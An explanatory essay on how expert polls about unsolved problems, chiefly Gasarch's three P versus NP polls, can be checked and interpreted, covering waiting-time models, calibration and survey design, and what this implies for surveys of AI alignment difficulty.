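# Expert polls on long-open problems, and what they imply for surveys of AI alignment difficulty

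## What a poll on an unsolved problem asks, and how it can be checked

Specialists sometimes poll one another about problems that none of them can yet solve. One well-known series of polls concerns P versus NP, a question in theoretical computer science that has been open since the early 1970s. Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, reported the first in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002). He wrote that it was "hard to say for sure" whether the field was making progress, and that he had turned to polling because he lacked the mathematical tools to settle the matter. Over six months he posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he had, and 100 people answered. He wrote that the poll would not bring anyone closer to a solution but could be an objective report on subjective opinion. He published two further polls, in 2012 and 2019.

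People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, are in much the same position. Nobody can directly measure how much of the problem remains, but it is easy to survey researchers about how hard they think it is. The older problems offer some evidence about whether a change in answers from one survey to the next would be a sign of progress, because researchers have since solved a few of those problems and many of the dates that experts once gave have passed.

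### Finding an answer and checking one

P versus NP is about the difference between finding a solution and checking it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* illustrates this with a party. A guest who is told that he must know Rose, the lady by the dessert tray, can confirm it at a glance, but without the hint he has to search the whole room. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these towns of under 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, since anyone given such a route can add up its length. Everything in P is also in NP, and the open question is whether the two classes are the same.

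A "no" is harder to establish. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one processor, to show that no shorter tour existed.

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced several results close to this question. OpenAI and Anthropic claimed faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying a long list of logical conditions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November both companies also released proofs that VP differs from VNP. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Eurasia Review pointed out in early December that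 none of this settles P versus NP, and it still described the VP–VNP result as a claim.

### Direction, date and method

Gasarch asked his colleagues three main questions, each of which needs its own check. The first, as worded in his 2012 poll, was "Do you think P = NP or not?" This is a direction question, meaning that it concerns which answer is true. He then asked when they thought the problem would be resolved (a date question) and what kinds of techniques they expected (a method question).

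Once mathematicians accept a proof, it shows which answers to a direction question were right. How long acceptance takes depends on the standard. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022), which offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his prize in 2010.

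Computer checking can be far quicker. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it with Claude, the company's AI model. It was in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and members of the Lean community certified it the next day. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* therefore lists the hypothesis as mathematically solved, but gives the Clay Institute's status for it as "active".

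A machine check can verify a different theorem from the one its users had in mind. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) wrote that the issue is less a bug in Lean than a mistake in translation. The checkers addressed this for the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reported that two independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem against the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library.

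The choice of standard matters even more for date questions. Someone who had predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "by the end of 2026" is right by the Lean check but wrong by the prize rules, because the two-year wait rules out an award before late 2028. A date question should therefore specify an event as well as a year. Even then, while a problem stays open, the only predictions we can show to be wrong are those whose date has passed without a solution. Nobody can yet say whether 2060 was a good guess, and an answer of "never" cannot be confirmed at all.

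A single date also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Stephan Fenner of the University of South Carolina answered "never" in 2002, then listed how much he would bet on the problem staying open, from 5,000 dollars for five years down in steps to 200 dollars for forty. These stakes are more informative than "never" alone, but without odds they don't give probabilities. A forecast that a problem will be solved by a given date also counts as correct however early the solution comes, so a forecaster can be right by setting the date late enough. Gasarch has reported his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles with many constraints. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 by 2026, and in January 2026 by 2046. He counts a proof among the AI-written mathematics of 2026 as settling the conjecture,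 though he expects people to need time to read the new proofs and repair them where necessary. He says his last forecast was literally right but really wrong, because he had been thinking of ten to twenty years and the proof took seven months.

Method is the hardest of the three to check. Someone has to read the solution and decide whether it counts as, say, logic or combinatorics, and Gasarch found it difficult to sort even the predictions into such categories. The solution may also be hard to understand. Oliver Friedman, a respondent to Gasarch's 2019 poll, expected a neural network to find a proof that people could verify step by step without any intuition for why it was true. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines, and the Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it.

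Beliefs about which way a problem will be resolved are linked to beliefs about when. In 2019 Gasarch devised a question that used this link, and he put it only to people who believed that P and NP differ. He asked what they would believe if three eminent theorists knocked on their door at three in the morning, told them that someone had resolved the problem, and rushed off without saying which way. One clever algorithm could suddenly prove equality, whereas most theorists thought that a proof of inequality was a long way off. Early news of a solution is therefore some evidence for equality, and the answer shows whether a person is more confident that P and NP differ or that a proof of this is far off. Respondents quickly spotted a flaw in the design. The three theorists were known to expect inequality, which gave a hint about the news they had brought.

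### What would count as a solution

P versus NP is stated precisely enough that experts agree on what would count as a solution. Most problems for which experts predict a solution date are stated less precisely.

An expert who predicts a fusion energy gain above 1 in ten years and another who predicts fusion power on the grid in forty may not disagree, because they are predicting different things. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, which releases energy. Physicists measure their success by the gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel to heat it. A power station needs much more than a gain above 1. Suppose a machine delivers 50 megawatts of heating to its fuel and gets 500 megawatts of fusion power back, a gain of 10. If its turbines convert 40 per cent of that into electricity, the plant makes 200 megawatts. If its heaters, magnets and pumps draw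 200 megawatts, it has no electricity left to sell. Its engineers must also keep it running for months at a time, replace the parts that radiation damages, secure a supply of fuel, and produce electricity at a price that a utility will pay.

"Cure" has at least three meanings. The strictest is eradication, in which treatment removes every cancer cell, or every copy of a virus that can still multiply, from the patient's body. (Public health officials also use "eradication" for ridding the whole world of a disease, as with smallpox.) The second is remission, in which the disease is undetectable or inactive but may return. The third is control, in which the disease stays in check for as long as treatment continues, as it does for most people with HIV who take modern drugs. For Alzheimer's disease, halting the decline and restoring lost memory would be very different achievements. Cancer is many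 diseases, so "a cure for cancer" may not refer to a single event.

Success in alignment is even less clearly defined, because researchers have no agreed test for it. A pollster can ask how hard they think the problem is, but can't check their answers against anything like a verified proof or an electricity meter reading.

### The level of opinion and a shift in it

If nine in ten theorists expect P and NP to differ, that is evidence about which answer is true, but very little evidence about how close anyone is to a proof. Richard Karp, one of the founders of the subject, told Gasarch in 2002 that his only argument for inequality was that every attempt to find fast algorithms for the hardest NP problems had failed. Such failures can accumulate for decades and make everyone more confident without bringing a proof any closer. Jin-yi Cai of the University of Wisconsin also expected inequality,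 but saw no true substantial progress in the thirty years since theorists had formulated the problem.

The dates respondents guess come closer to what Gasarch wanted to know, because they express a view of how far the field is from a solution. But a single poll can't show whether the field is progressing. A median guess of forty years is compatible with a field that is advancing fast and with one that has stalled. Only a change in the guesses from one poll to the next could measure progress.

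Asking people at two different times is a better way to measure how their views have changed than asking them once to look back. Lipps (2021) warns in *Panel Surveys*, a guide to survey design, that memory errors usually spoil retrospective questions about subjective states. A pollster who wants to know what theorists thought in 2002 therefore needs answers collected that year.

### Whether the same people answered

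A pollster can repeat a poll by putting the same questions to a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section) or to the same people (a panel). Gasarch's polls are mostly repeated cross-sections, though he took whoever replied instead of drawing a random sample. Only 28 of the 152 people who answered his second poll had answered the first.

When a poll uses a new sample, the average can move even if nobody has changed their mind, which is called a composition effect. Suppose 100 alignment researchers rate the difficulty of their problem at 8 out of 10. A few years later they all still say 8, but 100 newcomers to the field say 6. The average has dropped to 7, and a headline could report that experts now find alignment easier. People can also change their minds without moving the average. As the encyclopedia entry *Longitudinal Research* explains, the net change between two censuses hides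 all sorts of movement by individuals, and opposite changes of mind can cancel out.

A panel also helps identify what caused a change. Lipps gives an invented example in which people with jobs rate their wellbeing at 8 and people who have just lost theirs rate it at 6. A cross-section would put the effect of unemployment at 2 points. Following the same people over time shows that the second group was already 1 point lower while still in work, so the true effect is 1 point. Similarly, if researchers familiar with a new alignment technique are more optimistic than the rest, they may have been more optimistic before they read about it.

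Panels can lose people who answer the first round and skip later ones, a problem called attrition (Hillygus and Snell, 2017). If discouraged researchers leave the field and stop replying, the panel's answers will become more optimistic even if nobody changes their mind. Taking part can also change how people answer, for instance by making them less likely to say "don't know".

Either design requires the questions and the procedure to stay the same, and Gasarch's did not. In his first two polls, people emailed answers in their own words. For the third, he used a web form with boxes marked "yes" and "no", and unusual answers became rarer. He suspected that people felt obliged to tick one of the boxes, although the form let them add comments or leave a question blank. When the format changes between rounds, we can't be sure how much of a change in the answers reflects a change in opinion.

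### Calibration and the Brier score

Experts' probabilities can be scored in standard ways once it is known whether the events happened. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. An expert who gives each of 20 conjectures an 80 per cent chance of being true is well calibrated if 16 turn out to be true and overconfident if only 11 do.

Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Someone who knows that about half of all conjectures in a field turn out true can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50 per cent" every time, but those answers don't help anyone tell which conjectures are true. The Brier score also depends on how well forecasters distinguish true cases from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.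 An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not. If 16 of her 20 conjectures are true, the expert scores 0.16. If 11 are true, she scores 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering "50 per cent" throughout.

Neither measure applies directly to the P versus NP polls. Gasarch noted in 2012 that in his two polls up to then he had not asked how strongly people held their opinions, and the share of people who choose an answer is not a probability. A hundred theorists who are each 51 per cent sure that P and NP differ will produce a unanimous poll, and so will a hundred who are certain of it. Even if respondents had stated probabilities, P versus NP can have only one outcome, which is too few to show whether the answers a group considers 80 per cent likely turn out to be right four times in five. Checking that requires many conjectures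 on which experts recorded a view before anyone knew the answer.

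## How predicted dates should move if experts reason well

How an expert's forecast should change while a problem stays open depends on how the expert thinks such problems get solved. Under some reasonable assumptions, the remaining time (the number of years from the forecast to the predicted solution) should stay the same for as long as the problem is open, and under others it should grow. An expert who said in 1990 that a problem was thirty years from a solution could therefore reasonably say the same in 2020.

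### A constant chance each year

Suppose that researchers have the same chance of solving a problem in every year it remains open, and that the forecaster knows this chance, called the hazard rate (λ). The probability that the problem is still open after t years is then e^(−λt). This falls to one half after ln 2/λ years, so the median wait is about 35 years at a rate of 2 per cent a year. The mean wait is longer, at 1/λ or 50 years, because a few problems stay open for a very long time. Neither figure depends on how long people have already been trying. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) compares this to a radioactive isotope, which has the same half-life from any starting moment, and notes that only an exponential curve has this property.

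The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reasoned this way in his answer to the 2019 poll on P versus NP, which Gasarch reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. Fortnow wrote, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." Events in a Poisson process arrive at a constant average rate, so he is assuming a rate of about 1.4 per cent a year if fifty years is his median, or 2 per cent if it is his mean.

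Clyde Kruskal did the opposite and kept his date from the first poll, 2036, so that he could "be wrong only once". His predicted wait halved from 34 years to 17, although he didn't claim that the field had advanced. Peter Shor chose the 2050s because he thought nobody could see more than 30 years ahead, and he meant only that he didn't expect a solution before then. Someone who reasons like Shor will give a date at least 30 years away in every poll.

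The constant-rate model assumes that the forecaster knows the rate, which is doubtful. If the median wait is 30 years, a problem has a 25 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after 60 years and a 6 per cent chance after 120. Most people who saw a problem stay open that long would begin to suspect that the true rate was lower.

### An unknown chance each year

A forecaster who is unsure of the rate can spread her belief over many possible rates. The gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers, is convenient for this. It has a shape parameter, *a*, and a second parameter, *b*, measured in years. Roughly, she starts as if she had already seen *a* solutions in *b* years of work on similar problems, so her average estimate of the rate is *a*/*b*.

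Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives a probability of (b/(b+t))^a that the problem is still open after t years. Each year without a solution adds one to b, and her estimate of the rate falls to a/(b+t). The probability that the problem then lasts another s years is ((b+t)/(b+t+s))^a. Setting this to one half gives her median remaining time:

(b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1)

The result depends heavily on how sure the forecaster was at the start. Two forecasters might both start with an average rate of 2 per cent, but one is nearly certain of it (a = 20, b = 1,000) and the other has very little to go on (a = 1, b = 50). If both update correctly after fifty years of failure, the first forecaster's remaining time rises from 35 years to 37, while the second's doubles from 50 years to 100.

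When a = 1 and b is close to zero, the remaining time equals the time already spent. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, describes fusion research this way. When the research programmes were 10 years old, a reactor was expected in another 10 years, and after 20 years it was expected in another 20. He called fusion "a self-similar problem, where the only time scale is the elapsed time". Turchi was recalling briefings from 60 years in the field, so his numbers illustrate the pattern and are not a dated record.

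The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same rule differently. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is an even chance that it will last at least as long again as it already has. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* shows that Gott's rule is equivalent to a hazard rate of one divided by the present age, and applies it to Gott. He was 46.3 years old on 27 May 1993, so the rule gave him a one in three chance of living past 139. The rule fails here because we know a lot about how long people live. For a research problem, too, age is the right guide only if we have no better information, such as how long it takes to build the next experiment.

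A related idea, Lindy's law, uses the mean instead of the median. It holds that the expected future life of a technology or an idea is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives from this that lifetimes must follow a power law. In the gamma model, the mean remaining time is (b+t)/(a−1), which also grows with age but is infinite if a is 1 or less. A forecaster who follows Turchi's pattern can therefore report a median date but not a mean date, which is a good reason for pollsters to specify the one they want.

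### A project with visible stages

Engineers often know what they have to do next, even if they don't know how long it will take. Suppose a project has five stages that must be done in order, and each stage, once begun, has a 10 per cent chance per year of being finished. The median remaining time starts at 47 years. It drops to 37 when the first stage is done, then to 27, 17 and 7 as the next three are finished. The table compares this model with the other two, for a project that finishes a stage every ten years.

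| Years since work began | Known rate of 2% a year | Unknown rate (a = 1, b near 0) | Five visible stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 10 | 37 |
| 20 | 35 | 20 | 27 |
| 30 | 35 | 30 | 17 |
| 40 | 35 | 40 | 7 |

Between completions, the forecast in the last column stays the same. If the second stage takes 25 years, a forecaster who is sure of the rates will answer "37 years" throughout that stage, while one who is unsure of them will give longer and longer forecasts.

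People used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was 30 years away and always would be, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Turchi's explanation is that its engineers could build and test new versions quickly, which gave them a time scale for progress other than elapsed time. Fusion demonstrations may be too big and expensive for this, though Turchi, who works for the fusion company Compact Fusion Systems, saw some hope in smaller designs.

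Stages are harder to recognise in mathematics. When the AI companies released their proofs for the warm-up problem, VP versus VNP, in November 2026, Aaronson could not say whether P versus NP would follow in a day or a year. A day later he was writing about another OpenAI claim, this time about ω, the exponent that governs how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. OpenAI claimed a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, which means that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he now felt for the first time that a proof for P versus NP might not be far off.

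If the claim holds up, that is a sensible response to a finished stage, even one nobody had listed beforehand. Root.cz reported on 27 November that OpenAI had formalised the main claims of the matrix paper in Lean. Anthropic's VP–VNP proof had also passed three independently written checkers, but there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

### Why the date slips

In the two models without stages, the predicted date moves later every year that the problem stays open. This shift is foreseeable but not a bias, because it happens only if the problem stays open, and the forecaster had already allowed for the possibility that it would be solved.

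In general, a forecaster's probability for an event today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she expects, on average, to be more confident next year, she should be more confident now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster thinks an open problem has a constant hazard rate of 2 per cent a year. Her probability of a solution by 2050 is 45 per cent. If the problem is still open in 2030, her probability falls to 33 per cent because only 20 years remain. If someone has solved it by then, her probability is 100 per cent. She gives a solution by 2030 an 18 per cent chance, and 0.18 × 100 plus 0.82 × 33 is 45, so her average 2030 forecast equals her 2020 forecast. Her mean date for a solution also stays the same on average. It moves from 2070 to 2080 if the problem is still open in 2030, but the chance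 of an earlier solution offsets this. Median dates don't have to stay the same on average.

We poll experts about a problem only while it remains unsolved, so repeated predictions that a solution is 30 years away are not by themselves evidence of bad reasoning. A better test is whether experts are well calibrated across many unrelated problems. About half of the problems given a median of 30 years should be solved within that time.

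It also helps to ask for the probability of a solution by a fixed year, because the answer "35 years away" would look the same in two surveys taken ten years apart. In the example, ten uneventful years should lower the probability of a solution by 2050 from 45 per cent to 33. If the experts still say 45, they have either seen something encouraging or forgotten to account for the years that have passed.

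### Measuring whether beliefs move too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn the no-drift rule into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as π(1 − π), where π is her stated probability. This is highest at 50 per cent and zero when she is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in π. If she reasons well, her movement should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty, because she should change her mind only as much as she learns.

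Their example is a forecaster who watches two coin tosses and states the probability of two heads. She starts at 25 per cent, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either zero or 100 per cent, a total movement of 5/16. Each outcome of the first toss is equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

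Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew, while too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first opinion. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters changed their probabilities 20 per cent more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by close to the right amount, once the two economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

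Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If researchers do the same, they will move their predicted dates too much in response to a year's ordinary papers and too little in response to a breakthrough.

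This test would be hard to run on the polls in this field because it needs the same person's probabilities at several times, which the P versus NP polls don't provide. Augenblick and Rabin prove that expected values can't be tested alone, because any sequence of them could be rational. For instance, a small change in the chance of a very late solution can move a mean date by decades. Even with probabilities, one forecaster provides little evidence. Starting from 50 per cent, she would have to swing between 25 and 75 per cent about eleven times before their bound could reject good reasoning with 95 per cent confidence. The test is also better at detecting people who keep drifting back towards 50 per cent than people who drift steadily towards one answer.

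Testing only problems that are still open can also mislead. The forecaster who went from 45 per cent to 33 had a movement of 0.015, while her uncertainty fell by 0.027. She would seem to have underreacted, although she reasoned correctly. The test works only if it includes the problems that were solved early, which balance the others.

### Estimating the rate from past conjectures

One way to estimate the hazard rate for a famous problem is to look at how long mathematicians took to solve earlier conjectures. In December 2010 Arbesman and Courtland did this in *New Scientist* with 18 solved problems, and put the probability of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at roughly 50 per cent. If the hazard rate is constant, that implies a rate of about 5 per cent a year.

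Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems. A conjecture from 1971 can appear in such a sample only if its proof took less than 40 years, so longer waits are missing. In a published reply, a reader named Bolton objected that the method treats the past few centuries as one steady process, although there are now far more mathematicians and they have better tools, including computers.

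Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried again with a larger sample that included open problems. They took about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and dropped 16 that they could not date. Mathematicians had settled 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012. A constant settlement rate of 1 per cent a year fitted the data reasonably well, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69.

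Hisano and Sornette were right to be cautious about this result. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 per cent a year, so most of those on the list were recent, and long waits would be rare in the data whatever the true pattern. Conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle also seemed to be missing, probably because conjectures become famous when they stay open for a long time. When they simulated artificial lists of conjectures, three other kinds of waiting-time curve fitted about as well as the constant rate, which they chose because it was the simplest.

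Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, used another Wikipedia sample, collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. It applied the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open problem as unsolved up to its present age. The curve was again close to exponential, but with a half-life of 117 years, or a rate of about 0.6 per cent a year. Bergal warned that people may remember old conjectures better if they were solved, which would make the waits look too short. People may also remember hard conjectures better than easy ones, which would make the waits look too long.

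We can't tell from these samples whether a problem's prospects of being solved worsen with age. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, written with Ken Regan, compared Hisano and Sornette's rate with Gott's rule and found that they conflict for conjectures older than about 87 years. The gap is small at first. A century-old conjecture has a 67 per cent chance of lasting another 50 years under Gott's rule, and about 61 per cent if its chance of being solved is a steady 1 per cent a year. A few dozen old conjectures are too few to show which is closer to the truth. In *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (Lipton, 2020), Regan said that P versus NP had been open so long that it was leaving the range where data on other conjectures could help.

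At the end of their paper, Hisano and Sornette nevertheless gave a best guess for P versus NP, a 41 per cent chance of a solution by 2024. They don't set out the calculation, but a rate of 1 per cent a year gives 41 per cent over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem. By 2012 the problem had been open for 41 of those years. Over the remaining 12, the same rate gives only 11 per cent, or about 13 if the rate grew by 2 per cent a year. The published figure seems to apply to a new conjecture rather than one known to be still open.

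No solution had been accepted by the end of 2024, and in December 2026 Eurasia Review noted that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. This counts only slightly against the *New Scientist* forecast, because an event with a 50 per cent chance fails to happen half the time. The forecast's Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.17 for a forecast of 41 per cent and 0.01 for one of 11 per cent.

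Bolton's objection has held up better than any of the estimates. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, fewer than one of the 84 conjectures open in 2012 should be solved each year on average. At the start of 2026, that rate implied a 1 per cent chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within the year. Gott's rule implied 0.6 per cent, because the conjecture was then about 166 years old. A mathematician working with an AI model produced the proof that Lean's checkers certified in November. Almost none of the solutions in either sample had been produced that way.

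## Repeated surveys: the P versus NP polls of 2002, 2012 and 2019

Gasarch asked theorists much the same questions three times between 2001 and 2018, and nobody solved P versus NP in that time. According to his published percentages, the share of theorists who thought P and NP differ rose from each poll to the next, while the share who expected a solution before 2100 fell and then recovered. The rise mostly disappears if we leave out the people who didn't take a side, and the recovery depends on totals that don't match the tables they come from.

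### Who answered, and how

Gasarch labels each poll by the year he published it, although people answered in 2001, 2011 and 2018. The first poll had 100 respondents. For the second, he emailed the questions to people and posted them on his blog (Gasarch 2012, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*). He hoped for 200 replies and got 152. He planned the third for 2021, but Lane Hemaspaandra, who edits the complexity column in *SIGACT News*, asked for it early so that it could appear in his hundredth column. That poll had 124 respondents.

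In 2012 Gasarch avoided the online survey tool SurveyMonkey because he wanted people to be free to write things like "I hope P vs. NP is never resolved!" He used it in 2019, with the loss of unusual answers described earlier. He also got far more answers to each question, at least 80, whereas some questions in the first two polls had drawn fewer than 20. On a side question about randomised algorithms, all 13 people who commented in 2012 agreed, but only 65 per cent of 94 did in 2019. Gasarch suspected that the form had led people without a real opinion to give one, and that more non-experts had taken part.

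The little Gasarch reports about the 2019 respondents fits this. Of the 94 who gave their highest degree, 61 had a doctorate, and of the 80 who gave the year of their degree, 34 had received it since 2011. Some respondents weren't entirely serious. Gasarch wrote in *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!* (2019), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow, that five people, more than named any one human, expected the problem to be solved by Harambe, a gorilla at Cincinnati Zoo who became an internet joke after his death.

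The table sets Gasarch's published percentages beside the same answers recalculated.

| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| P ≠ NP, as published | 61% | 83% | 88% |
| P ≠ NP, among those who chose a side | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| Solved before 2100, as published | 62% | 53% | 66% |
| Solved before 2100, among those who answered (published totals) | 78% | 56% | 68% |
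| Solved before 2100, among those who answered (adding up the rows) | 78% | 66% | 61% |
| Median date | 2030s | 2060s to 2080s | 2050s |

### Which answer theorists expected

In 2002, 61 people thought that P and NP differ and 9 thought they are equal. Another 22 gave no opinion, and 8 said something else, such as that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle the question. In 2012, 126 thought they differ and 12 thought they are equal. Gasarch then saw a "definite trend" towards inequality. In 2019, the counts were 109 and 15, and nobody abstained.

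Among respondents who chose a side, 61 of 70 in 2002, 126 of 138 in 2012 and 109 of 124 in 2019 thought P and NP were unequal, or 87, 91 and 88 per cent. Random samples of this size would often differ by that much even if opinion had not changed. If the share had stayed at exactly 87 per cent, the published figure would still have risen from 61 per cent in 2002 to 87 in 2019, because everyone in the 2019 poll chose a side. This accounts for 26 points of the 27-point rise.

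This could still be a real change if 22 undecided theorists had made up their minds, but some of them may have skipped the question. Gasarch wrote in 2002 only that they "offered no opinion", while his later tables list them under "don't know". The web form probably explains why nobody was undecided in 2019, but it can't explain the fall between the first two polls, because people answered both of those by email and the 2012 wording invited other answers.

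Gasarch reports that 24 of the 28 people who answered both the 2002 and 2012 polls chose P ≠ NP both times. At most four of them can have switched to that view, which accounts for less than 3 points of the 22-point rise. His totals imply that about half of the 72 people who replied only in 2002 chose P ≠ NP, compared with about 80 per cent of the 124 who first replied in 2012. Most of the rise therefore came from different people answering. The field as a whole may also have become more convinced during those ten years, but with two samples of volunteers we can't separate that from a change in who volunteered.

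A few people changed their minds, and not all in the same direction. Stas Busygin, who had worked on fast algorithms for a hard problem about networks, predicted in 2002 that someone would prove P equal to NP in 2010. In 2012 he retracted this and chose inequality. Jim Owings, a mathematician at the University of Maryland, switched from inequality in 2002 to equality in 2012, though he admitted that equality was "intuitively false". These two changes cancel out in the totals.

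Respondents' confidence barely changed either. Among those who thought P ≠ NP, 7 of 61 (11 per cent) volunteered some doubt in 2002, and about 16 of 125 (13 per cent) did in 2012. Gasarch had not asked them about doubt, so the true level was probably higher.

Failure to find a fast algorithm can by itself raise confidence that P does not equal NP. Marius Zimand of Towson State University, a respondent to the 2002 poll, said that if P equals NP, someone would prove it within 10 years, and that if they differ, a proof would take at least 100. Anyone who agreed with him should have been much surer by 2012 that they differ, since no one had proved them equal.

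### Prize-winners and experts

Gasarch looked separately at 21 eminent respondents to the 2012 poll, because people had asked him what "the bigshots" thought. Each had won a major award, such as the Turing Award or the Fields Medal, or belonged to one of the American national academies of science and engineering. Seventeen chose P ≠ NP (two of them only weakly), two chose P = NP and two didn't know. This is almost the same as the result for all respondents.

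In 2019 he defined experts differently, as people known to have thought seriously about the problem, and called everyone else "the masses". He reported that 99 per cent of the experts thought P does not equal NP, against 87 per cent of the others. He didn't say how many experts there were, but their answers to other questions (31, 62 and 7 per cent on one, 70, 23 and 7 on another) fit a group of about 13. No share of 13 people comes to 99 per cent, so he probably meant that all of them agreed. If so, this is weak evidence that experts differ from other theorists, because 13 people picked at random from a large group in which 88 per cent hold a view will all hold it about one time in five.

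Gasarch reported that 55 per cent of the experts expected a solution before 2100, compared with 69 per cent of the others. He added that both groups were confident about the answer but not about when someone would prove it.

### When they expected a solution

According to Gasarch's published figures, the share of respondents who expected a solution before 2100 fell from 62 per cent in 2002 to 53 per cent in 2012, then rose to 66 per cent in 2019, slightly above the 2002 level. The 2019 figure amazed him because he could see "little (no?) progress" since 2012.

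These are shares of all respondents, including 21 people who left the question unanswered in 2002 and eight who said they didn't know in 2012. Nobody said so in 2019. Among those who gave an answer, the shares are 78 per cent in 2002 (62 of 79), 56 per cent in 2012 (81 of 144) and 68 per cent in 2019 (84 of 124). By this measure, theorists still became more hopeful after 2012, but they were less hopeful in 2019 than in 2002.

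Even the recovery that amazed Gasarch may be a counting error, because the tables don't add up. The rows for 2012 sum to 130 answers from 152 people, and those for 2019 sum to 132 answers from 124 people. If we calculate the share from these sums instead of the published totals, it falls both times, from 78 per cent to 66 and then to 61.

The 2012 text also mistakenly gives the share who expected a solution after 2100 as 63 per cent, but the table shows 63 people, or 41 per cent. Both later tables leave out seven people who named a date between 2100 and 2110 in the first poll, although the totals still include them.

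The median date is less sensitive to these problems, but they still affect it. If we treat "never" and "a long time" as later than any named year, the median is in the 2030s for the 2002 poll and the 2050s for the 2019 poll. For the 2012 poll, it is in the 2060s if we use the rows, and in the 2080s if we assume the missing answers fall where the totals put them. If we count only people who named a year, the medians for the 2002, 2012 and 2019 polls are in the 2030s, 2050s and 2040s.

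The median remaining time was therefore 30 to 40 years in 2001, 50 to 80 years in 2011 and 30 to 40 years again in 2018. In the two waiting-time models without visible stages, the remaining time either stays the same or grows while a problem is open, so neither explains a rise followed by a fall. The changes in who answered, and how, more likely explain it.

If the published totals for 2019 are right, these changes could account for much of the recovery. The experts' 55 per cent is almost the same as the 56 per cent for everyone who answered in 2012, so a larger share of non-experts could have raised the average by itself. The form may also have contributed, as the number of people who answered only "a long time" fell from 22 to 7.

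Some respondents did have a new reason for optimism. Ryan Krusinga wrote in 2019 that the problem would be solved sooner than people think because artificial mathematicians would become good enough to help with advanced proofs. Bogdan Grechuk expected that within 20 years a mathematician's job would be to press a button and see whether a proof came out. Gasarch doubted that a computer would solve P versus NP. The AI proofs of 2026 have so far supported Krusinga and Grechuk on mathematics in general, though not on this problem. Gasarch printed only a few such comments, so we can't tell how many respondents changed their predicted dates because of AI.

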